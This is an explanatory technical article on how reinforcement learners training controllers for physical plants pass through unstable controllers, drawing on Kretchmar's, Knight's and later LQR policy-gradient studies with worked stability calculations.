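# Transient instability while reinforcement learning trains a controller for a physical plant

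## Unstable controllers found partway through training

Reinforcement learning can train a controller by trial and error, guided by a score. The controller reads measurements from a plant, which is the device or process under control, such as a motor or a distillation column, and sends signals back to it. Together they form a closed loop, which is stable if the plant settles again after a disturbance. A learner that ends with a stable controller may first try others that make the plant oscillate or diverge. This transient instability does no harm in a simulation, but a real plant has to survive every controller that the learner tries.

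Around 2000, a group at Colorado State University used reinforcement learning to try to improve industrial controllers. The group kept the existing controller and added a small neural network, the actor, beside it. The plant received the sum of their two signals. A second network, the critic, estimated how much tracking error each actor signal would lead to in the long run, and the training rule adjusted the actor's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to lower that estimate. In simulation, the combined system often ended up tracking better than the old controller alone. In some runs, though, the actor's weights made the plant oscillate partway through training, and the reports of those runs include enough detail to work out why.

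### A mass on a spring

Kretchmar (2000), in *A Synthesis of Reinforcement Learning and Robust Control Theory*, trained such an actor on a simulated mass with a spring pulling it back and friction slowing it down. The controller had to push the mass so that its position followed a target, and the target jumped at random within the range −1 to 1, on average every 20 time steps. With p for position, v for velocity and u for the control signal, the plant obeys two equations:

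p(k+1) = p(k) + 0.05 v(k)

v(k+1) = −0.05 p(k) + 0.9 v(k) + u(k)

The existing controller was a PI controller, the standard industrial type, which responds in proportion to both the current error and the error accumulated so far. Kretchmar set its two gains, the factors that multiply these errors, very low, at 0.01 and 0.001, to leave the network something to improve. The actor had three hidden units using tanh, an S-shaped function that rises steeply around zero and flattens at −1 and 1. Its only inputs were the current tracking error and a constant. Training lasted 20,000 time steps, the second half at lower learning rates.

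He ran the training three times. In two runs, a stability test limited how far the weights could move before the next check, and in the third nothing limited them. All three finished with similar weights and almost identical tracking. He gives figures for one of the limited runs, in which adding the actor to the PI controller reduced the squared tracking error over a ten-second test from 246.6 to 76.3.

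The third run differed from the others partway through training. Kretchmar simulated the plant with the actor's weights from that stage, and the mass went into a limit cycle, a self-sustaining oscillation of fixed size that attracts nearby motions, instead of settling at its target. An engineer who tested only the finished controller would have missed this, since the weights had changed by then and the final loop was stable. The problem matters more on a real machine, which has to operate under these intermediate controllers during training. Kretchmar writes in his abstract that most physical plants cannot tolerate even momentary instability.

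This is one snapshot from one run, and he does not say how many of the 20,000 steps the learner spent at weights like these. The limit cycle was probably less violent than its plot suggests. The plot's vertical axis runs to 30 in each direction, compared with 1.5 in the plots of the stable controllers, but the plot shows velocity and the control signal as well as position.

### Why the swing stops growing

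The plant is simple enough to show where such a limit cycle comes from. The calculation below, which is not in the dissertation, uses Kretchmar's plant equations but leaves out the PI controller's integral term and replaces the three-unit actor with a single unit.

Start with a controller that pushes in plain proportion to the error, with total gain K. If the target is zero, then u = −Kp, and substituting this into the plant equations gives the characteristic equation

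(z − 0.95)² + 0.05K = 0.

Its roots are the factors by which a deviation is multiplied at each step. For positive K they are a complex pair, 0.95 ± i√(0.05K), with squared magnitude 0.9025 + 0.05K. The deviation dies away if this is below 1, which requires K < 1.95. For negative K the roots are real, and the larger one reaches 1 at K = −0.05. So the loop is stable for gains between −0.05 and 1.95. At K = 1.95, the deviation oscillates with constant amplitude, advancing about 18.2 degrees per step and completing a cycle in just under 20 steps.

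The PI controller's gain of 0.01 is near the bottom of this range. With that gain and no integral term, the mass would come to rest only a sixth of the way to its target, because the spring holds it back. The integral term slowly makes up the rest. A gain of 1 would bring the mass 95 percent of the way without the integral term, but oscillations would then shrink by only about 2.4 percent per step, so the mass would keep oscillating for a long time after every jump of the target. Raising the gain improves accuracy but reduces damping, which reaches zero somewhere above a gain of 1.

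Suppose the actor's output is V tanh(We), where e is the tracking error and V and W are the actor's two weights. For small errors, tanh(We) is close to We, so the actor behaves like a proportional controller with gain VW. For large errors, the output cannot exceed V, so the ratio of output to error falls. Control engineers capture this with an effective gain called the describing function. They assume the error is a sine wave, take the component of the actor's output at the same frequency, and divide its amplitude by the error's amplitude.

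If V = 10 and W = 1, round numbers chosen for illustration, the actor's gain for very small errors is 10. Its effective gain is about 8.1 for a swing of 1 and 4.0 for a swing of 3. At a swing of 6.5 it is 1.94, and the fixed gain of 0.01 brings the total to 1.95, the value at which an oscillation keeps its size. At a swing of 10 the effective gain is 1.3.

The total gain is above the limit for swings smaller than 6.5, which therefore grow, and below it for larger swings, which shrink. The motion settles at an amplitude of about 6.5 with a period of about 20 steps, while the target stays between −1 and 1.

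Near the target the total gain is about 10, and at that gain a deviation grows by 18 percent per step. A nudge of 0.01 would grow into a swing of several units in roughly 40 steps, or 0.2 percent of Kretchmar's training run. The true number of steps is somewhat higher because the growth slows as the actor's output flattens. A learner that only just crosses the limit does far less harm in the same time. At a gain of 2.5, a deviation grows by 1.4 percent per step and needs around 340 steps to grow a hundredfold. The harm to the plant therefore depends on both how far past the limit the weights go and how long they stay there.

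The calculation treats the oscillation as a pure sine wave, although the actor's output at this size looks more like a square wave. The plant smooths that output, so the strongest unwanted component, at three times the main frequency, makes up only about 4 percent of the position's swing. The missing integral term matters even less, since it would contribute a gain of about 0.003 at this frequency. The equations also imply that velocity swings about 6.3 times as far as position in an oscillation with a period of 20 steps. If the limit cycle in the dissertation had a similar period, the plot's tall axis mostly reflects velocity, and the mass probably moved by less than 5 in each direction, which is still several times the range of the target.

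A limit cycle is a relatively mild outcome, and whether instability stays that mild depends on the plant. When the actor's output flattens, the loop behaves much like the plant under its old controller, which is stable, so large swings die down. A plant that runs away when nothing acts on it, such as an inverted pendulum, lacks this protection. For example, if its deviation grows by 10 percent per step when left alone and the actor can push by at most 1, then any deviation above 10 grows by more than the strongest push can remove, and the plant diverges whatever the actor's input weights are. Within that range, too much gain can still produce a bounded oscillation, but a gain under 0.1 lets even a small deviation grow until it leaves the range. Such a plant needs a minimum gain at all times, and the flattening of tanh removes gain when the deviation is large.

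A purely linear controller has the same gain however large the oscillation, so once the gain is too high, the oscillation grows exponentially on any plant until a motor reaches its limit or something breaks.

### What a failed stability test establishes

Kretchmar simulated the intermediate weights and also ran two stability tests on them. The first was mu-analysis, a method from robust control, which deals with plants that engineers know only approximately. It replaces each tanh with an unknown gain between 0 and 1 and looks for the smallest deviation from 0.5 that would make the loop unstable. Mu is the reciprocal of that deviation, expressed as a fraction of the permitted 0.5. If mu is below 1 at every frequency, no gain in the range can destabilise the loop, and the controller is proved stable. The intermediate weights gave a mu of 1.3, so a deviation of about 77 percent of the permitted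 0.5 would be enough to destabilise the loop. The second test used integral quadratic constraints, which are inequalities relating a component's input to its output, and it did not prove stability either.

Kretchmar goes a little too far when he takes both results as confirmation that the loop was unstable. A mu above 1 means that the range of stand-ins for the network includes one that destabilises the loop, but the actual tanh network may never behave like that stand-in. He acknowledges elsewhere in the chapter that the test is conservative and that a system that fails it might still be stable.

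In the single-unit example, a mu of 1.3 can occur both when the loop oscillates indefinitely and when it settles. If the unknown gain may be any fixed number between 0 and 1, mu reaches 1.3 when VW is about 2.2, which is above the limit of 1.94, and the loop does oscillate. If the stand-in may also shift the signal in time, which allows for more kinds of behaviour, mu already reaches 1.3 when VW is a little over 0.5, where the loop settles for every fixed gain in the range. For the spring, the evidence of instability is the simulated limit cycle, and the mu of 1.3 is consistent with it.

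### The distillation column

The second plant on which unrestricted learning went through unstable controllers is a distillation column, which separates a mixture into two chemicals. Kretchmar took the model from a textbook on robust control by Skogestad and Postlethwaite. Two flows, u1 and u2, control two concentrations, y1 and y2. After the column has had time to respond, the relation between them is

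y1 = 87.8 u1 − 86.4 u2

y2 = 108.2 u1 − 109.6 u2

The two columns of the matrix nearly cancel when added, so raising both flows by the same amount barely changes the concentrations, while raising one and lowering the other changes both a great deal. The matrix's singular values, which measure its strongest and weakest amplification, are 197.2 for flows moving in opposite directions and 1.39 for flows moving together, a ratio of about 142.

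This makes the column hard to control. Suppose the controller raises both flows by one unit, which is a change in the weak direction, but the first valve delivers 20 percent too much and the second 20 percent too little. The flows then rise by 1.2 and 0.8, which is the intended change plus an unintended 0.2 in opposite directions. The column amplifies the intended part by 1.39 and the unintended part by 197.2, so the error produces a response about 28 times as large as the intended one (again, this calculation is not from the dissertation).

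Kretchmar used exactly this mismatch. He had no real column, so he used a second copy of the model in its place, with the first input strengthened by 20 percent and the second weakened by 20 percent. A conventional decoupling controller, which inverts the original model so that each input affects only one output, worked almost perfectly on the original model. On the altered copy, a step that should have taken one concentration to 1 and left the other at 0 sent the first to 6.5 and the second above 7 before they came back. This test, which involved no learning, shows how easily the plant is upset.

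If a proportional controller handled the two directions separately, the weak direction would tolerate 142 times as much gain as the strong one before the loop became unstable. But changing a single weight in the actor generally changes the gain in both directions. A change large enough to help in the weak direction can easily make the gain in the strong direction far too high.

Kretchmar added his actor to a robust controller, a cautious design meant to work for every column within the 20 percent uncertainty. The system's full state has twelve variables, but he gave the actor only the two tracking errors to keep the networks manageable. The actor had four hidden units. Training covered 500,000 seconds of simulated time, nearly six days, with one of the two targets switching between 0 and 1 every 2,000 seconds.

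In the run without restrictions, the actor went through several unstable controllers. The dissertation plots the response of one of them, whose weights gave a mu of 1.2. The final weights of a second run, which kept to certified regions, gave 0.22. Given what was said above about reading mu, the plotted response is the better evidence. The dissertation gives no tracking error for the end of the unrestricted run. *Robust Reinforcement Learning with Static and Dynamic Stability*, a set of slides by Anderson, Young and colleagues in the same group, reports that learning without the stability constraints eventually reached the same good performance, but with periods of instability along the way.

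The closest thing to a count of the unstable controllers is "several." There are no repeated runs from different starting weights and no record of how long the unstable periods lasted. Kretchmar also reports that learning on this plant was sensitive to its settings, and that even the gain in performance was difficult to obtain. Other learning rates might well have produced more unstable controllers, or none. The runs show that a learner can pass through unstable controllers on its way to a good one, but they provide almost no evidence of how often this happens.

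### Two masses and a controller with memory

Eight years later, at the same university, Knight (2008) reported a similar episode with a different kind of network in *Stability Analysis of Recurrent Neural Networks with Applications*. His simulated plant has two masses in a row, connected by springs and dampers, with the first mass attached to a fixed point. The controller pushes the first mass but measures only the position of the second, which has to follow a target between −2 and 2. The springs stiffen as they stretch, and friction acts on the first mass. A machine with a flexible arm poses much the same problem, since the motor is at one end and the part to be positioned is at the other.

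The actor was a recurrent network with three internal units, which feed back into each other and so retain some information about past inputs. It received the tracking error and the measured position. This time no fixed controller worked alongside it. Knight acknowledges that in practice there would be one, and that his critic was unrealistic because it received the full state of the plant. He kept the learning part simple because he wanted to study stability.

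He trained the actor and critic for 5,000 simulated seconds on a simplified linear model, then continued training them on the full simulation, which included friction and stiffening springs, at ten updates per second with no limits on the weights. The plant became unstable whenever the target was near zero. (He gives the length of this run as 1,000 seconds, but his plots and printed weights come from as late as 3,600 seconds.) The loop was still unstable when the weights were fixed at their 3,600-second values and the target was held at 0.2, so the instability came from the controller itself, not from the ongoing weight changes.

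Knight does not explain why the instability appeared only near zero, but the shape of tanh suggests an answer. A tanh unit responds most strongly to small changes when its input is near zero. When the target is far from zero, so is the measured position, which the network receives as an input. Some units will then sit on the flat part of the curve and respond weakly. The same weights can therefore give a low gain around one target and too high a gain around another. The plant also changes with position because the springs stiffen, so tanh may not be the full explanation. Whatever the cause, a controller can pass a test at one target and fail at another, and testing only at large targets would have missed this instability.

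Unlike in the spring case, it is not clear that this run ended well. After 5,000 seconds of unrestricted training, Knight tested the controller on a fixed sequence of targets with learning switched off. The mean squared tracking error, which the controller was trained to reduce, had fallen from 0.349 to 0.108. The mean square of its control signal had risen about fourfold, from 6.3 to 24.9. Knight could find no finite bound on how much the loop might amplify its input, so he could not prove the final controller stable. He had no such proof for the weights at the start of learning on the full simulation either. The final controller may still have been stable, but the loop had been unstable during training, and the good final score did not reveal that.

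The controller could perform well without passing through unstable weights. One of Knight's other runs accepted an update only if the new weights were provably stable, and also steered the weights away from the limit. It ended with an error of 0.100, slightly better than the unrestricted run.

A smaller example in his introduction suggests the same thing. It has a single mass, a PI controller and one tanh unit with two weights, few enough to map every combination between −4 and 4. Many of these combinations are provably stable, and others make the mass oscillate. Some stable settings track better than the PI controller alone, and these are not near the edge of the stable region. Knight adds that in other problems the best settings can lie right beside the edge. A learner in those problems would have to work close to instability even if it never became unstable.

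### A policy that diverged and stopped the learning

The learner recovered in the Colorado State runs, but *Optimization of fluid mixing by reinforcement learning using limit cycles* (Shimizu, Watanabe and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which it did not. The study simulated a closed cylinder, 8 centimetres across, that mixes the liquid inside it by turning about its own axis. Steady turning is useless for mixing because the liquid soon rotates with the cylinder as if it were solid. The learner had to find out how to keep changing the cylinder's speed or direction.

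The simplest policy, or control rule, that they considered sets the vessel's acceleration from its present speed v(t) and its speed a moment earlier:

dv/dt = θ0 v(t) + θ1 v(t − 1)

The learner adjusts the two numbers θ0 and θ1. If θ1 is zero and θ0 is positive, the vessel accelerates more the faster it turns, so its speed grows exponentially. This is the linear case from above, with no tanh to flatten the response. Shimizu and colleagues show an example run in an appendix in which the speed diverged during training.

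The divergence also ended the learning. The score was a long-time average of the energy in the liquid's motion along the axis, and a quantity that grows without limit has no such average. Without a usable reward, the learner could not gather the experience it needed to correct θ0 and θ1. This run does not strictly show transient instability, since no good controller followed, but it does show that a learner may not recover from an unstable period. In Kretchmar's spring example, by contrast, the plant swung within bounds, so the learner kept receiving finite errors that it could learn from.

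They replaced the linear rule with a Liénard system, a pair of equations with two numbers for the learner to adjust. One number sets the pace of the motion, and the other sets its waveform, from nearly sinusoidal to nearly square. For any positive values, the equations have a single stable limit cycle, so the vessel's speed settles into a regular back-and-forth and cannot diverge. They left the learning algorithm's other settings unchanged. Learning was now steady and converged after about 5,000 episodes of 20 seconds each. The learned motion has a period of 3.64 seconds and reverses just before the liquid starts to turn as one body with the vessel. A separate sweep over a grid of settings found its best result at similar values.

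The guarantee that the speed stays bounded comes from the equations for the vessel's motion, and it applies to a real mixer only if the drive can produce that motion against the drag of the liquid. In the model this holds by definition, because the policy specifies the total of drag and applied torque, and the simulation moves the vessel wall to match. The mixing study shares this limitation with the Colorado State runs described here, which were also all simulated. Real motors saturate, which can keep an oscillation bounded where the equations would have it grow. Real valves stick and respond late, and the delay can destabilise a loop that is stable in the equations. The simulated runs are therefore not a reliable guide to how severe the instability would be if the same weights controlled a real machine.

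### Oscillations that belong to the task

The mixing vessel also shows that a limit cycle need not be a fault. A vessel that settled at a constant speed would have been stable in the usual sense but bad at mixing. Walking is a more familiar example, since a robot whose joints settled at a set point (a fixed target value) would stand still. A steady gait repeats the same motion with every stride, and it is an attracting limit cycle because the legs return to that motion after a small stumble.

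Learned controllers can develop such cycles without anyone designing them in. In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained recurrent networks of several designs on mazes and video games. Once the networks had adapted to a task, their internal states traced closed loops. When the researchers disturbed a network's memory or its position in the game, it left the loop briefly and then returned to it. Pairs of runs that started very close together converged with trained networks and diverged with untrained ones. Part of the rhythm comes from the tasks, which restart whenever an episode ends, and none of them involves a physical plant. The result lends some support to the idea that training can produce stable cycles by itself, but it does not show that a learned gait on a real robot would be stable.

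Whether an oscillation counts as a failure therefore depends on what the plant is supposed to do. In Kretchmar's spring example, the mass was meant to come to rest at its target, so any lasting swing, however small, was a fault. For a walking machine, the fault would be a gait that does not recover after a push or whose swing keeps growing. A monitor that stops the learner at the first sign of sustained oscillation would suit the spring and the distillation column but not a walking robot, because it would stop training as soon as the robot learned to walk.

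## How learning updates leave the set of stabilising controllers

The learners in the previous section adjusted their controllers to lower a cost, and some of them made the plant unstable on the way. A plant with one state variable is enough to show how this happens. Let x be the deviation from the set point, u the control signal, t the time step and k the controller's gain:

x(t+1) = 1.2 x(t) + u(t), with u(t) = −k x(t)

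Without control, the deviation grows by 20 percent per step. A controller with gain k multiplies it by 1.2 − k at each step instead. The loop is stable when this factor lies between −1 and 1, so the stabilising gains are those between 0.2 and 2.2. Below 0.2 the controller is too weak to stop the growth, and above 2.2 it overcorrects, which makes the deviation change sign and grow at every step. The calculations on this plant are not from the works cited here, which mostly treat larger systems.

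### Steps that are too long

Suppose each time step costs x² + u² and the plant starts at x = 1. Over an endless run the total cost is

C(k) = (1 + k²) / (1 − (1.2 − k)²),

which is lowest, at 1.95, when k is 0.794. Control engineers call this kind of problem a linear quadratic regulator (LQR): the plant is linear, the cost is quadratic, and anyone who knows the plant can compute the best controller exactly. A learner that uses policy gradient descent instead measures the slope of the cost at its present gain and moves the gain downhill by the slope times a step size.

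At a gain of k = 0.25, the loop is barely stable. The cost is 10.9 and its slope with respect to k is −207. A step size of 0.01 therefore raises the gain to 2.32, where each time step multiplies the deviation by −1.12 and the plant diverges. A step size of 0.001 raises it only to 0.46, where the factor is 0.74 and the loop is comfortably stable. Both updates correctly raise the gain, but the larger one overshoots the range of stabilising gains.

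This happens because the slope is steepest where the loop is closest to instability. At a small distance d above the lower edge, the slope is about −0.52/d², so halving the distance quadruples it. At k = 0.21 the slope is −5,200, and the step size of 0.001 that was safe at 0.25 now sends the gain to 5.4. No fixed step size is safe at every stabilising gain. Near the optimum, step sizes up to about 0.28 are safe, and a step size of 0.001 takes 98 updates to halve the remaining error. A step size tuned on runs that begin with a good controller may therefore fail on a run that begins near the edge.

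The largest safe step size also depends on the strength of the actuator. If the same control signal pushes the plant ten times as hard, the range of stabilising gains shrinks to between 0.02 and 0.22, and the slope becomes about ten times as steep. Starting from the same factor of 0.95, the largest safe step size falls from 0.0094 to about 0.0001. In simulations reported in *Continuous-Time Policy Gradient from Discrete Data* (2026), a step size that suited one actuator strength did not necessarily suit one ten times greater. On an LQR problem, plain policy gradient produced large spikes. Reducing the step size to a tenth removed them but slowed learning at first. The simulations also included proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which clips its updates to keep each new policy close to the old one. Its results depended heavily on the learning rate and little on the clipping limit.

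### What small steps guarantee

*Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods for the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Fazel, Ge and colleagues, 2018) proved that gradient descent reaches the optimal LQR controller if it starts from a stabilising one and takes small enough steps. This is harder to prove with several state variables than for the one-state plant because the set of stabilising gains may not be convex, so a controller halfway between two stabilising ones may be unstable.

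Averaging the gains of two stabilising controllers can produce an unstable one. One proof of this uses at least three state variables, but two are enough if each has its own control signal. Suppose one controller makes the next x₁ 10 times the present x₂ and the next x₂ zero. Another makes the next x₁ zero and the next x₂ 10 times the present x₁. Either controller brings both variables to zero in two steps. With the average of their gains, the next x₁ is 5 times the present x₂ and the next x₂ is 5 times the present x₁, so the state grows fivefold at every step.

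The cost also becomes infinite at the edge of the stabilising set. Standard convergence proofs require a limit on how quickly the slope can change, and the formula −0.52/d² shows that there is no such limit near the edge. Fazel and colleagues found that the cost is smooth enough for a convergence proof away from the edge. They also proved that the gap between a controller's cost and the best possible cost is at most a constant times the squared size of the gradient, so descent cannot stall at a poor controller. As long as every step lowers the cost, the learner also stays away from the edge, because the cost there is higher than it was at the start.

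The permitted step size depends on the cost of the starting controller and on the size of the plant's matrices, which are unknown in model-free learning. The proof also requires the starting states to vary in every direction. *Boundary Collisions and Weak Excitation in LQR Policy-Gradient Flows* (Liu, 2026) shows that without this variation the gains can reach the edge of the stabilising set even under gradient flow, the limit of infinitely small steps.

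Liu's example is a continuous-time system with two state variables and one control signal. Without control, x₂ grows at a rate of 3.74 and drives x₁. The controller is u = −k₁x₁ − k₂x₂, and every training run starts with x₂ at zero. The stability margin is the rate at which the slowest part of a disturbance dies away. Near the edge of the stabilising set, this margin is roughly 8.66k₁ + (k₂ − 3.74). According to Liu's formulas, the learner there lowers k₁ at a rate of 0.54 and raises k₂ at a rate of 0.94. Because the margin depends far more strongly on k₁, it falls at a rate of 3.75 and reaches zero in finite training time.

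In this case, the cost keeps falling right up to the point where stability is lost, so an engineer watching it would get no warning. A slowly decaying motion adds much to the cost only if the training runs set it off, and they do so less and less as the stability margin shrinks. Liu constructed such cases for every number of state variables from two upwards, and they survive small changes to the plant and the starting gains.

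The remedy is to vary the starting states in the missing directions, but weak variation gives little protection. Liu proves that the smallest margin near the edge of the stabilising set is proportional to the square root of the strength of the added variation, so if the variation is a hundred times weaker, the learner passes about ten times closer to instability.

### Gradients estimated from trials

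A learner without a model has to estimate the gradient of the cost. In the method that Fazel and colleagues analyse, the learner shifts the gain at random, runs the plant, and multiplies the measured cost by the shift. The average of these products over many trials points in the direction of increasing cost, but the product from a single trial can point in almost any direction.

In this example the gain again starts at k = 0.25, and each trial shifts it up or down by 0.03 and runs long enough to measure the full cost. An upward shift to 0.28 gives a cost of 7.0 and a slope estimate of +234. A downward shift to 0.22 gives a cost of 26.5 and an estimate of −882. If the learner updates after each trial with a step size of 0.001, the upward shift leads to a gain of 0.016, which is unstable, and the downward shift leads to 1.13. Averaging the two estimates gives −324, which would have moved the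 gain to a safe 0.57. The trials themselves can also be unstable before any update. With shifts of 0.06, half of them would run the plant at an unstable gain of 0.19.

One response is to average so many trials that each update is nearly exact, but this means long waits between updates. Li and Xie (2026), in *(Cheap) Stochastic Policy Gradient Converges with High Probability for Linear Quadratic Regulator*, prove that this much averaging is unnecessary. They note that earlier proofs for noisy updates based on few trials either held only with some constant probability or described the average outcome, and that proofs of the second kind assumed the controllers would stay stable throughout. That assumption leaves out the main difficulty, which is that the cost becomes infinite once a controller is unstable, and the theory no longer covers the next gradient estimate.

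The proof first limits the size of a single update. For any cost level, there is a fixed distance such that moving a controller at or below that cost by less than this distance keeps it stable, and the step size must be small enough that no update moves further. On the one-state plant, a controller that costs no more than 10.9 has a gain between 0.25 and 1.95, so it is at least 0.05 from the edge of the stable range. Even with exact gradients, this rule would limit the step size to about 0.00024, a quarter of the value that worked above, and noisy gradients would lower the limit further.

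Many unlucky updates in a row could still move the gain out of the stabilising set. Li and Xie bound the combined effect of the updates. Their random errors partly cancel, so the sum of the errors grows more slowly than their number. With this bound, every controller in the sequence is stabilising with a chosen probability, say 99.9 percent. Raising that probability takes little extra data, because the amount needed grows only with a power of the logarithm of the inverse of the permitted failure rate. The result assumes a stabilising initial controller, a known limit on the size of the starting states, and starting states that vary equally in all directions.

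### Updating the controller while the plant runs

Estimating gradients from trial runs suits a simulator or a machine that an operator can reset. A plant in service follows one uninterrupted trajectory, so the learner has to update the controller while it is running the plant. *Stability-Certified On-Policy Data-Driven LQR via Recursive Learning and Policy Gradient* (2024) described the stability of the combined system, in which optimisation, learning and control affect one another, as an open challenge.

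*Data-enabled Policy Optimization for the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2023) presents DeePO, a method that needs only a finite amount of data, provided the inputs were varied enough to show how the plant responds. Zhao, Dörfler and colleagues then developed a version that learns online. At each time step, it applies the current controller's input plus a small random signal and measures the resulting state. It adds the measurement to a fixed-size running summary of how inputs, states and next states vary together. It then rewrites the current gain in terms of that summary, so it can compute a policy gradient without further trials, and takes one gradient step.

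The accuracy of the gradient depends on the data. If noise led the learner to estimate that the one-state plant grows by 10 percent per step instead of 20, a gain of 0.15 would look stable with a factor of 0.95, while the real factor would be 1.05. *Direct Data-Driven Linear Quadratic Tracking via Policy Optimization* (Kang and You, 2026) extends DeePO to plants that must follow a moving target. For a linear plant with bounded noise and inputs that keep exciting it, the paper guarantees that the excess cost shrinks steadily to a remainder inversely proportional to the signal-to-noise ratio, and that the plant's state stays within fixed bounds throughout.

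In *Biased Stochastic Gradient Descent under Local Geometry, with Application to Data-Driven LQR* (2026), when the learner controls the plant that supplies its data, the step size must keep each gain inside the stabilising set and prevent the gains from changing too quickly. Fast switching can destabilise a plant even when every gain is stable (a later section explains how). Small gradient steps help with both requirements. A learner that instead recomputes the best controller from its latest model of the plant can change the gain abruptly.

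The most demanding physical test among these studies used a riderless bicycle. In *An Adaptive Data-Enabled Policy Optimization Approach for Autonomous Bicycle Control*, Persson, Zhao and colleagues ran it at about 8 km/h, a speed at which it falls over without control. They report that the combined controller followed the desired lean angle more precisely than their fixed controller alone or a conventional reinforcement learner. They computed DeePO's starting gain from 300 measurements, with an extra penalty that favours robust controllers, and used shorter steps when the data were noisier. To reduce oscillation, they also updated the gain less often than the sensors sampled.

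A fixed controller running beneath DeePO stabilised the bicycle throughout, so the experiment shows that DeePO can improve a loop that another controller already stabilises. The stability argument is also weaker than the one for linear plants. It treats the bicycle's nonlinearities as a bounded disturbance, which is reasonable while the lean stays below 30 degrees and the steering angle below 45 degrees, but it does not independently prove that the bicycle stays within those limits. *Direct Adaptive Control of Grid-Connected Power Converters via Output-Feedback Data-Enabled Policy Optimization* (Zhao, Leng and colleagues, 2024) proposes the method for another plant whose behaviour shifts during operation, a power converter that can become unstable as the grid around it changes. Persson and colleagues describe the tests of that version as simulations.

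### Costs that leave out the distant future

The guarantees above rely on unstable controllers having infinite cost. Much of reinforcement learning instead uses a discounted cost, which multiplies the cost t steps ahead by γᵗ, where γ is below 1. Discounting can keep the total cost finite even when the plant diverges. With γ = 0.5, the one-state plant has a finite cost for any gain between −0.21 and 2.61, and its cost is only 3.57 when it is left uncontrolled.

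An unstable controller can even have the lowest discounted cost. With γ still at 0.5 and the penalty on control ten times larger, the cost per step is x² + 10u². The optimal gain is then 0.144, which multiplies the deviation by 1.056 at every step. The deviation doubles about every 13 steps, but by then the discount has reduced the weight of each step's cost to about one part in 7,000. The optimal gain without discounting, 0.488, gives a stable loop, but its discounted cost is 66 percent higher. A perfect optimiser, with exact gradients and tiny steps, would therefore leave the stabilising set in this example and not return.

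*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control*, a tutorial by Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), includes a stability argument that fails in this example. Without discounting, the optimal future cost falls at every step by the cost just incurred, so it is a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity whose steady decrease proves stability. With discounting, only γ times the next state's future cost has to be lower than the current state's, so the future cost itself can rise. At the gain of 0.144, it rises by 11.5 percent per step.

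On this plant, the discounted optimum with a control weight of 10 is stable once γ exceeds 0.588. With a very large control weight, the threshold rises to 1/1.2, or 0.833. A common choice such as γ = 0.99 would therefore be stable here. But the threshold depends on growth per time step, which is small when sampling is fast. If a plant's deviation doubles every second and the plant receives 500 control updates per second, the deviation grows by only 0.14 percent per step. With a very large control weight, γ would then have to exceed 0.9986 for the optimum to be stable.

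Using the average cost per step over an infinite run avoids the problem, because this average is infinite for any unstable loop if random disturbances keep exciting the plant. *Expert-Guided Online Reinforcement Learning for Stable and Sample-Efficient Control of Dynamical Systems* (2025) uses this average partly for that reason and describes it as a natural barrier that helps to preserve stability. However, the learner then needs a stabilising controller to start with. *On the Gradient Domination of the LQG Problem* (2025) points out that, for controllers that receive only noisy measurements, the gradient is undefined at an unstable controller, so no step size can help. Some methods therefore discount heavily at first and reduce the discounting as the controller improves, as a later section describes.

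Short episodes have much the same effect as discounting. With the cost x² + 10u², no discount and episodes of three steps, the best fixed gain for the one-state plant is about 0.12, which does not stabilise it. With four steps, the best gain is 0.22, which barely stabilises it.

In *Example When Local Optimal Policies Contain Unstable Control*, Song, Slotine and Pham (2022) found oscillation and drift in policies whose training looked successful. They used PPO to train a simulated robot to press a peg against a surface at a chosen position and with a chosen force. The stiffest surface was 31 times as stiff as the softest. A simple proportional controller with a suitable gain could do the whole task without error.

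Because stiffness varies, a controller can score well on average and still be unstable on some surfaces. Under the paper's simple sampling formula, a proportional force controller at 500 updates per second is stable only if its gain times the surface stiffness is below 9. A gain of 0.3 is therefore stable for stiffnesses below 30 and unstable above that. If all stiffnesses between 1 and 31 are equally likely, it is unstable on one surface in thirty. A learner that maximises its average score can still settle on such a gain, because a faster response on the other surfaces can outweigh the instability on that one. The training episodes lasted 8 seconds, which limited the penalty for instability. In an endless undiscounted run, a diverging error would outweigh any benefit from the faster response.

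Song and colleagues tested the policy every 1,000 training episodes on 8,000 runs of 16 seconds each. The share of runs ending with an error above 0.2 rose from 0.06 percent after 5,000 episodes to 0.85 percent after 9,000, and most of the runs with the largest errors were oscillating. The training score did not reflect this. When they varied the robot and the surfaces beyond the training range, the policy from episode 5,000 missed the required accuracy in most runs. A version of PPO with a stability constraint built from a model of the robot had at most 8 such failures in 8,000 runs.

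Song and colleagues attribute the drift to the limited length of the episodes, since a policy can hold the peg near its goal for 8 seconds and let it drift away afterwards. They also used a discount of 0.99, which at 500 steps per second reduces the weight of a cost one second ahead to less than 1 percent. The discount may have contributed as much as the episode length, and the experiment did not separate the two. The experiment covered only one simulated task, and they leave open how often the problem occurs elsewhere.

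### Value estimates that lag behind the controller

Many learners estimate the future cost from each state, usually called its value, and change the controller based on that estimate rather than computing the gradient of the total cost. This can be very safe if the estimates are exact. Policy iteration alternates between calculating the value of the present controller and choosing the action that minimises the immediate cost plus the value of the next state. On the one-state plant with cost x² + u², a controller's future cost is Px² for some number P, and the improved gain is 1.2P/(1 + P). Starting from 0.25, the gain goes to 1.10, then 0.829, then 0.794. The first change is large, but the gain stays inside the stabilising range.

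It has to stay inside, because the old controller's value serves as a Lyapunov function for the new one. The new gain k′ minimises the immediate cost plus P times the next x², so it cannot do worse than the old gain, for which that sum is P when x = 1. Hence P(1.2 − k′)² is at most P − 1 − k′², which is less than P, and the factor 1.2 − k′ must lie between −1 and 1. Kleinman proved in 1968 that policy iteration preserves stability for continuous-time LQR problems, and Hewer proved it in 1971 for discrete time. Fazel and colleagues show that policy iteration is a particular gradient method with a step size of 1. (Their printed formula has an extra factor of two that their proof omits. Taken literally, it would send the gain from 0.25 to 1.95, where the cost is the same, and then back again.)

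With discounting, exact policy iteration is not guaranteed to keep the controller stabilising. For a discount factor of γ = 0.5 and a control weight of 10, it takes the gain from 0.488 to 0.222 and then to 0.150, which does not stabilise the plant.

It also fails when evaluation stops too early. Vernade and colleagues explain that a learner typically evaluates a controller by starting from a value of zero and repeatedly adding the next step's cost. Suppose deviations are lightly penalised, with a cost of 0.01x² + u² per step, and the present gain is 0.25. The controller's true value is then 0.74. After three rounds of evaluation the estimate is only 0.197, and the improvement step gives a gain of 0.1975, just below the stable range. A fourth round would raise the estimate enough to give a stabilising gain of 0.240. On this plant, the new gain is stabilising exactly when the estimate exceeds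 0.2.

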